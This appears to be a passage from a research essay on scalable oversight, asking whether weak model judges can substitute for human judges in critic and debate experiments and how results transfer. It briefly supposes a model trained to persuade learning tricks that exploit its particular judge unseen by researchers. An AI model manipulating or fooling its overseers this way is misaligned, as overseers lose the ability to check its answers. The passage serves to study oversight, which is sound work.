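A defender of the substitution can reply that the weaker model's particular errors don't matter. Researchers want to know whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger model, and people are one example of a weaker judge. Burns and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that it works with any pair of weak and strong models. If an oversight method succeeded with many different pairs, researchers could reasonably expect it to work with people too.

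But results so far depend on more than the gap. The first two pairings in the table of critics had almost the same gap in problems solved on the same programming task, yet the critic improved one judge's score by 14 points and the other's by about 1. One could argue that the relevant gap is in judging solutions, which did predict the gains. Researchers would still have to measure that gap for people and find out whether people check what a critic tells them.

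An overseer may also face a model with different aims. If a strong model always tries to help and is better informed than a weak judge, the judge does best by accepting its answers, and the experiment doesn't test oversight. Debate avoids this by making one debater argue for a wrong answer. The judge's particular weaknesses then matter, because that debater will look for them.

### Conclusions that survive different errors

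Weak models' wrong answers on school tests often differ from people's, so it is safer to assume that their errors as overseers differ too. Researchers can still use a weak model to check that an experiment runs as intended and to show that a method can work for at least one kind of limited judge. If a method fails with several quite different models, researchers have good reason to look for a flaw before they pay for human judges, though people might still succeed with it.

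Debate's lead over consultancy is better supported, because it appeared with both human and model judges. Khan and colleagues also varied the debaters and prompts over several rounds of human experiments, and debate did better in every round that included both methods. But the human evidence covers only questions about stories the judges couldn't read. Findings about hidden information probably carry over to people more easily than findings about mathematics or code, because everyone who hasn't read a story lacks the same information, while people and models can lack skill in different ways.

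Researchers cannot assume that accuracy figures, confidence thresholds or the best number of rounds found with a weak model judge will apply to human judges without testing them on people. The same is true of evidence that training a model to persuade a weak judge is safe. The model may learn tricks that work only on that judge, and the researchers would never see the tricks that work on people.

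The size of an effect matters even for planning the human test. A researcher would need about 70 independent verdicts per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the 22-point lead that debate had with model judges, but about 220 to have the same chance of detecting the 10-point lead it had with people.
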